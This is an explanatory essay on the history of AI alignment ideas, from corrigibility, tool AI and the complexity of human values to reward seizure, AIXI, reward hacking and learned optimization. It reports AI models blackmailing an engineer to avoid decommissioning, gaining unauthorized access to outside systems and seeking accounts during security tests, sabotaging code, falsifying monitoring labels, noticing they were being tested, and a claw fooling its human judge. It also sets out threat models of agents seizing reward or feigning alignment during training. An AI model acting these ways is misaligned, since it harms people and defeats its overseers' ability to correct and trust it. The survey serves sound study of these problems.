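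Developers now use reinforcement learning on the most capable models, but they don't write a utility function for those models, so they have nowhere to add the correction from *Corrigibility*. A developer can train a model to accept shutdown, but then has to test it to find out what it has learned. Soares and colleagues had expected some mismatch, and thought the eventual framework would probably look nothing like theirs. The calculation with the button still applies to any system that weighs a task against a shutdown in roughly that way, however it came to do so.

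### Karnofsky's tool

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long criticism of MIRI. He thought a powerful maximizer would be extremely dangerous, since even a small mistake in a carefully designed utility function could be fatal, but he did not see why anyone had to build one.

Karnofsky's alternative was "tool AI", and his example was Google Maps, which works out a good route and displays it but does not drive the car. An agent calculates which action would best achieve some result and then carries it out. A tool does the same calculation but reports the answer, along with the likely consequences and some alternatives, to a person, who can ignore the plan if it looks terrible. Karnofsky thought software developers naturally worked this way, because they wanted to see what a program recommended before they relied on it.

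Yudkowsky replied the next month that Google Maps is easy to supervise because everybody knows what matters about a route, above all how long it takes. A plan to cure a disease might have millions of consequences, too many for anyone to read. To report the important ones, the machine would have to know what people consider important, which was much of the problem he was already working on.

His reply shows that a tool would not automatically be safe, but pausing to inspect its plans would still help. People can reject a plan they don't fully understand, or ask for a simpler one. The more serious weakness in Karnofsky's proposal is commercial, because a customer who has accepted a thousand good recommendations in a row will want to stop reading them and let the machine act on its own. Wiener had worried in 1964 about the same wish to leave decisions to the machine.

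### Doubts about the model

Karnofsky assumed that tools and agents are clearly different things. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) instead describes a range. It runs from a thermostat, through a system that also opens the windows, to one that builds a mining empire to keep the room at exactly 68 degrees. Real maximization takes too much computation for any physical system, so humans and machines fall short of it.

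A system can be useful without coming close to maximizing a goal. Grace imagines a housecleaning robot built from a huge number of reflexes, such as one that moves it north whenever it is in the hallway. It would reliably tidy the house, but it would not look for strange new ways to do so, and it has no reflex that would make it redesign itself. A machine that tried to fix its own inconsistencies would not always succeed, either. Suppose it prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a problem with oranges and decides to value them the same as pears, but its preferences still form a circle.

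Grace also doubts that customers want maximizers. Employers often prefer people who predictably follow the rules to people who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. If maximizers tend to cause expensive surprises, businesses have a reason to stop well short of building them. This argument is good for harms to the customer but, as Grace concedes, weaker for harms to others.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test instrumental convergence, asking what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. He found that the agent would lean toward keeping its desires, leaving less to chance and keeping more options open, but not toward the other means on Bostrom's list. This is weak support for the view that catastrophe is the default outcome. However, as Bales and colleagues point out, nobody will draw an AI's goals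 at random. A random desire may be satisfied just as well by a world in which the agent no longer exists, but companies will ask for work that takes time, and a system has to be running to do it.

Imitation offers a different reason for optimism. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) argues that language models learned to reason mostly by imitating people, and picked up roughly human aims along the way. The classic arguments imply that better reasoning brings more maximizing, but the essay finds no sign of this in chatbots. Bostrom acknowledged in 2012 that a digital mind might inherit its motives from a human template, but he was thinking of brain emulation. A language model is a much looser copy, made from the writing of millions of people with very different motives, so it is hard to say whose aims it would inherit.

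### Models that optimize and act

The essay itself contains the best reply to this argument, which is that reasoning models do more than imitate, because developers also reward them for answers that a program can check. AI Frontiers compares this with AlphaZero, which mastered board games by playing against itself and found strategies that seemed alien to people. Each round of this training reinforces whatever works, whether or not a person would have done it, so the model's aims could drift away from the human ones it started with. Even humanlike aims would not guarantee safety, since humans fight one another over scarce resources.

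Chatbots also became agents. The early ones were close to what Karnofsky wanted, because they produced text and a person decided what to do with it. Developers then connected them to browsers, code and company accounts, and people began giving them tasks that take hours. The engineer Eric Drexler has argued that advanced AI without goals of its own is possible and desirable. It may well be possible, but developers and customers have mostly chosen agents.

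In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to outsiders' computer systems during security tests. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The incidents involved seven runs, each lasting about 10 to 34 hours.

Part of the assessment resembles Omohundro's argument. Anthropic found recklessness, a tendency to keep working on the task even when this could do harm. In the most serious case, the model looked for money and accounts only because it needed them for its next step. When researchers replayed parts of that run with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model acknowledged that it might be causing harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

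But Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to conceal anything or evade oversight. In some runs the models tried to stop. Another model recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission. It attacked much less often in replays that included clues that it had none, whereas a machine whose only goal was to finish the task would have attacked just as often. In a simulated version of the worst case, newer models took harmful actions in roughly 30 percent of runs, compared with 80 percent for older ones. The recklessness therefore seems to depend a good deal on training, not just on having a task.

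The lack of concealment is only partly reassuring. The models did not face the threat of shutdown or retraining in the tests, and the theory predicts that they would hide something when they do. Anthropic was also judging its own products, although it has asked METR to investigate independently. Its assessment leaves out a separate incident that British government testers reported.

Anthropic's other main finding was that the models tended to conclude that real systems were simulated. They tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue, much as people do when they badly want to finish a job. Fresh copies of the most reckless model were much more likely to recognize the same evidence as real when researchers showed it to them piece by piece, without the history of the task. This fits the maximizer model badly, because the formula separates credences from utilities, and a good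 maximizer needs accurate beliefs whatever its goal. Here the task seems to have distorted the model's beliefs, or at least what it wrote about them.

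## Stating human values to a machine

Theorists who modeled AI as a maximizer generally assumed that somebody would have to give it a goal, and that a slightly wrong goal could be disastrous. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, some critics concluded that these theorists had expected machines to misunderstand what people want, and that a chatbot with common sense had proved them wrong. Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI replied that they had never expected machines to misunderstand this. Their old writings support that claim, but also show that they expected human values to be harder to describe than developers have found so far.

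### The Outcome Pump

Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, from November 2007, is about an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump. It contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless the outcome its user has specified occurs. The user can also set a different chance of a reset for each outcome. If P(o) is the ordinary probability of an outcome o, and r(o) is the chance that the device resets time after it, the outcome's new probability is proportional to

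P(o) × (1 − r(o))

If a fair coin toss has a 99 percent chance of being reset after heads and a 1 percent chance after tails, the odds become 99 to 1 in favor of tails.

In the story, the user's mother is inside a burning building, and he is in a wheelchair and can't go in after her. The device doesn't take instructions in English, so he identifies her with a photograph and sets the device to be less likely to reset the farther she gets from the center of the building. The gas main then explodes and hurls her body into the air. The explosion moves her farther than a rescue would, so the device is more likely to keep it. If a rescue is normally 1,000 times as likely as an explosion, but the device is 10,000 times as likely to keep the explosion, the explosion becomes 10 times as likely as the rescue.

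The user could rule out explosions, but then his mother might fall from a window and break her neck. Yudkowsky thought the user would never finish adding such patches, because he wants much more than distance. He wants his mother alive, unburned, not traumatized and still in touch with her family. He would let the family dog die to save her, but would rather not. A human rescuer would never consider blowing up the building, so the user doesn't think to forbid it. Yudkowsky concluded that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

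The complexity of value is the idea that even the shortest full description of what people care about is long. Yudkowsky added in 2009 that value is fragile, meaning that a description with one part missing can be worthless. According to *Value is Fragile*, a future that does not inherit human morals in detail "will contain almost nothing of worth." In one of his examples, an AI with every human value except boredom might find the most exciting experience possible and fill the universe with repetitions of it.

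The argument depends on human values having many parts and on any mistake in describing them being fatal. If a description has 1,000 separate parts and programmers have a 99 percent chance of getting each one right, the chance that they get everything right is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. With only ten parts, it would be about 90 percent. If most mistakes did little harm, the length of the description would hardly matter. The boredom example is convincing only for an AI that controls everything and that nobody can correct, since people already live with neighbors, governments and companies whose values differ somewhat from their own.

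### Writing a goal and pointing to one

In 2004 Yudkowsky had proposed Coherent Extrapolated Volition as a way to avoid writing the whole list. As Burden explains it, the machine should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they would like to be, wherever those wishes agree. Yudkowsky illustrated the difference between a request and a wish with a man named Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly believes the diamond is inside. Someone who knows it is in box B would not help Fred by giving him box A.

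Fred's case is easy because he would agree once he saw inside the boxes. Nobody can check in the same way what humanity would want if it were wiser. Burden treats the proposal as a design philosophy rather than a blueprint, and points out that it does not settle how much agreement it requires.

The proposal shortens the programmers' task, because the machine would learn most of the details by studying people. But somebody would still have to define "person", "wish" and "knew more" in code. Bostrom called the general problem value loading in *Superintelligence*. A programmer who wants a machine to make people happy can't just type the word "happy", because the definition must consist of operations that a computer can carry out. A crude substitute can lead to what Bostrom called perverse instantiation, in which the machine achieves the goal as written in a way its makers would hate. If the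 goal is to make people smile, it might paralyze their faces into smiles. Bostrom thought such a machine might understand that its programmers had meant something else, but it would still pursue the goal in the code.

He agreed that human values were too complex to write out in advance and that the machine would have to learn them. But an immature AI would lack the concepts to understand the goal, while a superintelligent one would have them but might resist any change to the goal it already had. The MIRI writer Rob Bensinger made a related point in a 2013 essay quoted in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023). Bensinger considered instructing an AI to adopt human values once it was intelligent enough to understand them, but objected that programmers would have to code that instruction too, before the machine could understand what they meant by it.

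Stating human values to a machine is much easier if it has already learned the relevant concept. In its 2017 research agenda, MIRI observed that nobody could plausibly write a rule for recognizing cats in pictures, but that people could build a system that learns to do so from examples. MIRI hoped that machines could learn values from data in a similar way. In mathematical terms, let K(V) be the length of the shortest program that computes human values V, and K(V | M) the length of the shortest one that can also call on a model of the world, M. If M already contains the right concept, K(V | M) can be far smaller than K(V), because the program can identify the concept without describing it in full, much as a name is enough to identify a face to someone who knows the person.

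A short pointer can still pick out the wrong concept. In a 2008 exchange with the AI researcher Shane Legg, Yudkowsky wrote that an unfriendly AI would naturally form a category of things that win human approval, and that this category would include bribes and deception. A programmer could point to that category in the mistaken belief that it meant "good".

### What the machine can say

The dispute about language models involves four claims:

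1. A machine can state what people want.
2. People can extract a usable description of human values from it.
3. The machine acts on that description.
4. It still does so when it is far more capable.

Current language models can state what people want in most everyday situations. If someone asked a model about the burning building, it would answer that the mother should come out alive.

Yudkowsky had not said that an advanced AI could not understand human wishes, which is the claim this would refute. The Outcome Pump is not an AI, as he stressed in a note he added to the essay in May 2024, and it understands nothing. In the exchange with Legg, he expected an unfriendly AI to model human moral reasoning very accurately, since it would use those models to manipulate people. MIRI also said in its agenda that it would not be enough for a system to work out what its operators intended. People,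 for example, know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but they use contraceptives anyway.

Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match people in general science. The early writers were right that a superintelligence would understand human wishes, but they did not foresee that much weaker machines would too.

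### Barnett's case for an easier description

Matthew Barnett accepted that MIRI never expected AI to lack an understanding of human values. He focused on whether people could get a usable description of those values, since a machine that merely understood them might lie about them or say nothing. GPT-4 answers questions in plain language about which outcomes are good or bad, and does so about as well as an average person. Barnett expected that people would soon be able to ask a model about any outcome and treat the answers as an adequate "human value function". MIRI had expected difficulty both in getting such a description and in making an AI care about human values. Barnett argued only that the first difficulty had turned out to be smaller, not that GPT-4 cares about those values.

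Yudkowsky replied that he had always distinguished a machine's predictions from its preferences, and that he had never, since 1996, expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what a human would approve of. In his view, the complexity of wishes matters because all that detail has to get into the machine's preferences. Another reply in MIRI's defense was that a programmer could also write a very short instruction to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers what is good, and that nobody thinks this would make alignment much easier.

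The telephone comparison is only partly fair, because a stranger on the phone would be slow, know little about the situation and be unable to look at thousands of decisions an hour. As another commenter pointed out, a language model can be part of the system that makes the decisions. But the comparison shows that having a source of good advice is different from having a machine that follows it.

The old texts fit Barnett's reading better than the claim that the only hard part was ever getting an AI to care about human values. In August 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication", whereas beginners think it is forcing an AI to do what its makers want instead of following its own desires. He argued that no training data available during the AI's "childhood" could fully mark the boundaries of a category like "good". Barnett also cites Nate Soares of MIRI,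 who wrote in 2016 that safely extracting people's preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this a "pretty realistic" fictional depiction of AI, and his first explanation for the flood was that Mickey's objective had left out other things Mickey cared about.

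Barnett points out that Bensinger's 2013 essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care", describes a machine that pursues its written goal exactly and doesn't care what the programmer meant by it. The title alone suggests nearly the opposite, a machine that knows its instructions and ignores them.

Part of the confusion comes from the design these writers had in mind. A hand-built maximizer pursues whatever function its programmers write, so a wrong description of the goal also gives the machine the wrong motive. In 2007 there was little reason to separate description from motive. By 2017 Soares did so explicitly, saying that the critical work was mostly to design a good process for learning values and to connect the machine's search for plans correctly to the result. A language model has no place where programmers write in a goal, so it can provide the description without anyone having solved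 the problem of motive.

The two sides also mean different things by "human values". A model can report what people say they want, or what they would say if asked. Coherent Extrapolated Volition requires knowing what they would want after learning more and reflecting for a long time, which is much harder. Barnett replies that the 2007 essay set the lower standard, since it described the task as capturing the judgments its reader would actually make. That is true of the essay's burning building example, but Coherent Extrapolated Volition had already set the higher standard in 2004.

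A description of human values as good as an average person's judgment may be good enough for ordinary decisions but not for a powerful search. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is terrible but the description gives it a high score. A person who uses the description to score three plans will probably never notice the error. A machine that scores a million plans will find about 100 such plans, and if it chooses the plan with the highest score, it may well choose one of them.

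Yudkowsky objected for a different reason. He thought ordinary morality was the wrong thing to extract. He would rather give a powerful machine goals such as accepting correction and having little impact on the world, but he doubted that human writing contains them, because people do not have those values. A commenter answered that people do write about these ideas, so a model can learn them as concepts. This seems right, although learning a concept from text does not guarantee that it will apply clearly to a machine far more powerful than anything the text describes.

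So Barnett is right that people can now get a usable description of ordinary human wishes with less effort than MIRI's texts had suggested. Developers can also get one while models are still weak enough to retrain, which eases the timing problem Bostrom described. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behavior that Anthropic intends for its model in ordinary English rather than code. Nobody has shown that such a description would be safe for a superintelligence to maximize.

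### Getting a model to act on it

A model can describe good behavior and then behave badly. In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, models from several companies acted as agents in fictional ethical dilemmas. In one case, models with the goal of serving American interests learned from company emails that a man named Kyle was about to decommission them and was having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair. One of them wrote that using the information this way "could be considered blackmail" and then argued that its goal was important enough to justify it.

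In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why this happened and how to prevent it. They attributed it to Claude 4's safety training, nearly all of which had consisted of conversations without tool use. When the model had to act as an agent, they argued, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AI. As evidence, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

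Researchers trained versions of Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples, then tested whether each version would commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Without the extra training, the model did so in 22 percent of cases, on average across the three tests.

| Extra training | Amount | Rate of bad behavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
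| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set of examples with reasons | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The advice data is the most interesting case because it did not resemble the test. In it, a user had an ethical problem, such as whether to break a rule for a reasonable purpose, and the model only gave advice. Claude wrote each answer and then rewrote it with the relevant part of the constitution in view. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, the rate of bad behavior was 19 percent, so most of the benefit came from the quality of the answers rather than their subject.

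In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well, which reduced its blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The improvement from such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning on harmless behavior. These results count against the strongest version of the MIRI position, that nobody can point an AI's motives in a chosen direction. Developers can influence how a model acts, and explaining why an action is good seems to help more than examples alone.

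Their influence is unreliable, though. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in very different situations it behaved badly far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios. A low score may also mean that the model recognized the test. The research talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how Sonnet 4.5 seemed to have no misalignment in Anthropic's evaluations, partly because it had become much better at noticing when it was being tested.

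Kutasov and colleagues found another gap between knowing values and having them. After training on the constitution, their models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. Training on good answers about values did not close this gap, which remained in Opus 4.5.

Jack Lindsey gave a more pessimistic account in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), written for Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The May study also found that training on cases like the test did not carry over well, but Lindsey's account makes the success of the advice data look more like an exception than the normal result.

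Some evidence points the other way. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods reduced the faults, worked on tests the agents had not used, and outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. All ten faults already had public tests, so the result suggests that training can reduce a problem somebody has identified and measured, but Lindsey's concern is largely about contexts the training did not cover.

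Today's models therefore act on a reasonable idea of human values most of the time, and better training improves this, but they can still fail badly in unfamiliar situations. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reported in July 2026 that models from several developers had sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels meant for monitoring AI. MIRI was right that a machine's good answers about ethics would not determine how it behaves.

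### When the machine is far more capable

In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett goes further than in his argument about MIRI. He thinks the most natural explanation for GPT-4's good conduct is that alignment generalizes well, much as good character does in a person, and that this is significant evidence about later systems. He grants that it does not immediately follow that AI smarter than humans will be easy to align.

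Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, agrees about the present but is much more worried about the future. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he compared the extrapolated volition of Claude 3 Opus with that of a median human and said the choice was close, but he would probably choose Claude. People can therefore think current models have fairly good values and still expect serious trouble.

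Experiments have tested only modest increases in capability. The methods that Chen and colleagues studied still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as the one the agents had trained, but larger models are not necessarily superintelligent. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and they call aligning superintelligent AI an unsolved problem.

More capable models may also be harder to check. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Researchers could tell from what the blackmailing model wrote that it had recognized what it was doing. If a later model reasons silently, they will have to examine its internal activity to find this out, and Lindsey's team now prioritizes developing ways to do so.

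## Agents trained by reward

In the 2010s, many people who wanted to build general AI planned to let an agent act, reward it for good results, and leave it to learn how to achieve them. They did not expect to write the agent's goal in code or explain it in English. With reinforcement learning, engineers need a way to score results but don't need to know how to achieve them, so the same method could in principle teach a machine chess, cooking or medicine. This made the approach attractive but raised the question of what an agent might do to get its reward.

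### AIXI

The most complete theory of such an agent is AIXI, by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. He gave an early statement of it in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). AIXI combines decision theory, which finds the best action when the relevant probabilities are known, with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which supplies those probabilities.

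Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, explains how AIXI works. In each cycle, AIXI acts, then receives an observation and a reward. It treats every computer program that could have produced its experience so far as a possible description of the world. A program of length ℓ bits gets the weight 2^(−ℓ), so a program 10 bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much. AIXI uses these weights to calculate the average total reward each possible plan would earn over the rest of the agent's life, and takes the first step of the best plan. AIXI discards any program that a new observation contradicts.

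No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to consider every possible program. Hutter saw it as an ideal for practical agents to approximate, and by 2012 one approximation had learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker without being given the rules. Hutter thought AI had gone wrong early on by concentrating on deductive logic, and that reinforcement learning was the field that both aimed at general intelligence and took learning seriously.

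AIXI begins with almost no knowledge of the world. Hutter imagined a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain, which would have to learn vision, language and movement from scratch. Without a teacher, it would run out of battery. He also ran a contest to compress text from Wikipedia, reasoning that a program has to predict text well to compress it well. That idea is close to pretraining, but in AIXI prediction is only a means of getting reward.

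### Games, brains and robots

Shane Legg, who worked on AIXI with Hutter, helped found DeepMind in 2010. At the end of 2009, in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AI. The mean of his estimate was 2028, and he was 90 percent confident that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. He thought computing power would soon stop being the main obstacle and that the brain offered useful hints about algorithms. Neuroscientists had found that the brain uses a form of reinforcement learning that adjusts its predictions of future reward as new information arrives. Legg took this as evidence against people who had told him that reinforcement learning had nothing to do with general AI. He considered the cortex the hard part, but guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce models of sensory input powerful enough to fill its role.

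Carl Shulman asked in the comments how Legg could be so confident when other experts disagreed. Legg's dates have held up rather well so far. TIME reports that he first made the 2028 forecast more than two decades ago. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he has since given even odds that by 2028 an artificial agent will handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. His outline of the design was also partly right, since current systems combine a network that models its input with reinforcement learning, though he did not single out text as the input.

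Hutter wrote in 2012 that it would be "sensational" if a single algorithm could learn hundreds of old arcade games by trial and error. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) described how DeepMind's Atari program had learned 49 of them with the same network design and settings. The program outperformed earlier learning methods on 43 games and reached more than 75 percent of a professional tester's level on over half. In Breakout, it learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall so that the ball would bounce around behind the bricks.

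For each joystick action a in a situation s, the program's network estimates Q(s, a), the expected total discounted reward after that action. Training moves the estimate toward r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation, s′. The program stores its experiences and learns from random samples of them. Performance fell severely when the researchers switched off this reuse of stored experiences.

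DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 after learning partly from human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaZero, which learned without human games. It received only the rules and started with random play. Its network evaluates a position and suggests moves, a search improves on those suggestions, and training adjusts the network to better match the search's choices and predict the results of the games. After four hours of training, AlphaZero was better at chess than Stockfish, a champion program. In a 100-game match it won 28 games and lost none, although it examined only 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. Those four hours involved a lot of computation, with 5,000 specialized chips generating games throughout.

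OpenAI, founded in late 2015, started out in much the same way. Its Universe software let agents operate games and websites through a screen, keyboard and mouse. In 2019, OpenAI's agents beat the world champion team at the video game Dota 2, after training that at one stage covered the equivalent of 180 years of games a day. OpenAI also trained a robot hand in simulation and then had it solve a real Rubik's cube. The hand had learned to manipulate the cube, while a conventional algorithm worked out which faces to turn.

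These successes showed that the method was general, but each agent was narrow. DeepMind trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. Confidence in the approach still lasted into the era of large language models. In 2021 Silver, Singh and colleagues proposed in *Reward is enough* that powerful reinforcement learning agents could amount to general AI. In their example, a squirrel that minimizes hunger needs perception, memory and planning, and has to bluff other squirrels about where it has hidden its nuts. They thought a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness might similarly have to learn language, because what people say helps predict future messes.

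### Seizing the reward

A reward-trained agent is supposed to maximize its expected discounted reward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. This sum doesn't include the reasons people had for giving the rewards. If an agent can get more reward by taking control of the reward signal than by doing its job, taking control is the better choice under this objective. McCarthy described such a case in 1972 with his reward button.

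Suppose an agent earns 0.9 a step by pleasing its operator. Alternatively, it can spend five steps earning nothing while it seizes the signal, and then give itself the maximum reward of 1 at every later step. Over n steps without discounting, the totals are

- please the operator: 0.9n
- seize the signal: n − 5

Seizing the signal is better when 0.1n is more than 5, which means when the agent runs for more than 50 steps. If the attempt succeeds 95 percent of the time and failure earns nothing, the expected total is 0.95(n − 5), and seizing the signal is better only beyond 95 steps. At a success rate of 90 percent or less, it is not better however long the agent runs.

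Discounting future reward has a similar effect to shortening the run. Over an endless run with discount factor γ, pleasing the operator is worth 0.9/(1 − γ) and a certain seizure is worth γ⁵/(1 − γ), so the agent prefers seizure when γ is above about 0.979. DeepMind used 0.99 for its Atari program, but that program had no opportunity for seizure. The operator is therefore safe from an agent that discounts heavily, is too likely to fail at seizure, or receives close to the maximum reward for pleasing the operator. A more capable agent would be less likely to fail, and its owners would probably want it to work on longer tasks.

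*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) recounts a warning from Hutter's 2005 book that an agent which gets its reward from people might manipulate or threaten them. Hutter did not think AIXI would behave like a drug addict, since an early death would deprive it of future reward. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) summarizes a less reassuring argument by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau. They imagined a box that lets an agent alter what it observes. The reward is always 1 inside the box and averages less than 1 outside it, so an agent that maximizes reward uses the box.

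*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) extends the argument to society as a whole. An agent that wanted to keep its reward at the maximum forever would need electricity and spare parts, and might take over much of the economy to secure them. Until then, it might behave well to avoid suspicion.

One possible remedy is to change how the agent judges its plans. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts an agent that predicts its future reward with one that evaluates outcomes by its present estimate of what people want. The second agent has no reason to favor a plan just because it ends with a pressed button, but it might still drug people to make their wishes easier to satisfy. Bill Hibbard had run into a related problem with his 2001 proposal to reward AI for signs of human happiness in faces, voices and body language. He later acknowledged that an agent might alter people so that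 they expressed more happiness.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, kept the reward but changed the setting. Their version of AIXI learns from a human mentor, relies on the mentor less and less, and eventually learns that interfering with the outside world will not affect its reward. The result applies to an ideal agent and depends on a formal assumption, but it suggests that the danger comes from what the agent can influence as well as from the reward itself.

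A trained network also differs from AIXI in a way that weakens the whole argument. AIXI calculates future reward and chooses the plan that yields the most, whereas reward changes a network during training by strengthening whatever led up to it. The alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that people therefore should not assume that a trained agent wants reward. If an agent has never seized its reward signal, training has never reinforced seizing it. This is a good reply to anyone who infers the danger directly from AIXI's formula, but an agent that understands its training could still learn to aim for a high score, because that aim works on every task.

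### Problems in small agents

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four others published in 2016, moved the discussion from ideal agents to machines that engineers could build. Its main example was an office cleaning robot with five problems:

- Side effects: it knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- Reward hacking: if it gets a reward for seeing no mess, it closes its eyes.
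- Oversight: its owner cannot check every decision about what is rubbish.
- Exploration: it tries putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Changed conditions: habits that are safe in an office are dangerous in a factory.

Reward hacking means earning a high reward or score in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might close its eyes. Seizing control of the reward signal is a more extreme form. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was mostly a research agenda, so it did not show how common these faults were, but it did show that researchers could study a good part of the problem without assuming superintelligence or an intelligence explosion.

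That December, OpenAI described an agent it had trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course rather than for progress in the race. The agent learned to circle in a lagoon, where it could hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored about 20 percent more than human players. The agent exploited a real flaw in the scoring, but it had no information that the game was supposed to be a race, so it did not deceive anyone or disobey an instruction.

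In *The Off-Switch Game*, also from 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues at Berkeley asked when a robot would let a person switch it off. Earlier work had tried to find the right fixed value for a robot to assign to being shut down. *The Off-Switch Game* instead made the robot uncertain about what the person wanted. Suppose a proposed action has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately has an expected value of 2. If the robot first lets the person decide, and the person switches it off only when the action would be harmful, the expected value rises to 6, so the robot has a reason to allow the shutdown.

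- Act at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- Switch itself off: 0
- Wait for the person to decide: 0.6 × 10 = 6

Waiting is best because the person allows the good action and stops the bad one, so the robot benefits from the off switch and has no reason to disable it. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which is better than acting at once if e is below 0.4. But a robot that is 99 percent sure the action is good should wait only if the person errs less than 1 percent of the time. The result is therefore encouraging when the robot is uncertain and the person usually decides well, but much less so when the robot is confident. It also doesn't show how to train a network to have the right kind of uncertainty.

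*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and four others, examined what happens if training produces a network that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. Training selects networks that score well, and several goals might produce the same score. In one example, a cleaning robot learns to value sweeping dusty floors rather than having clean ones. Both goals lead to the same behavior in training, but the robot later finds that it can scatter the dust again, and does so to have more to sweep.

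The paper also described a worse case, in which an agent with its own long-term goal might understand that it was in training and behave well so that nobody would change the goal. The paper gave only theoretical arguments, but the simpler claim about goals later got experimental support. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues studied an agent that had learned a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. It still played skillfully, but it was pursuing something other than the coin. This shows that a correct reward is not enough to determine a goal, although it does not show that the agent was searching for plans internally.

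### From backflips to chatbots

For some tasks, nobody can write a good reward. A programmer would struggle to define a graceful backflip in terms of joint angles, but almost anyone can recognize one. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Legg, Amodei and others at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train agents from such human judgments. A person watches two short clips of an agent's behavior and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to assign rewards that predict these choices, and the agent trains on those rewards.

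If R(A) is the total predicted reward for clip A, the model gives the probability that a person will prefer A to B as

e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

The predicted chance that the person chooses the clip with the higher total is about 73 percent when the totals differ by 1 and 88 percent when they differ by 2. Training adjusts the reward model until its probabilities fit the choices people made.

A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. The researchers used 700 comparisons on standard tasks with simulated robots and 5,500 on each Atari game. People gave feedback on less than 1 percent of what the agents did. The results nearly matched training with a real reward on the robot tasks but were more mixed on Atari.

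The method removed the need to write a reward, but the agent still learned whatever earned approval, and it could learn to exploit people's mistakes. In one of the project's tasks, a simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera, which made it look to the human judge as though it had succeeded.

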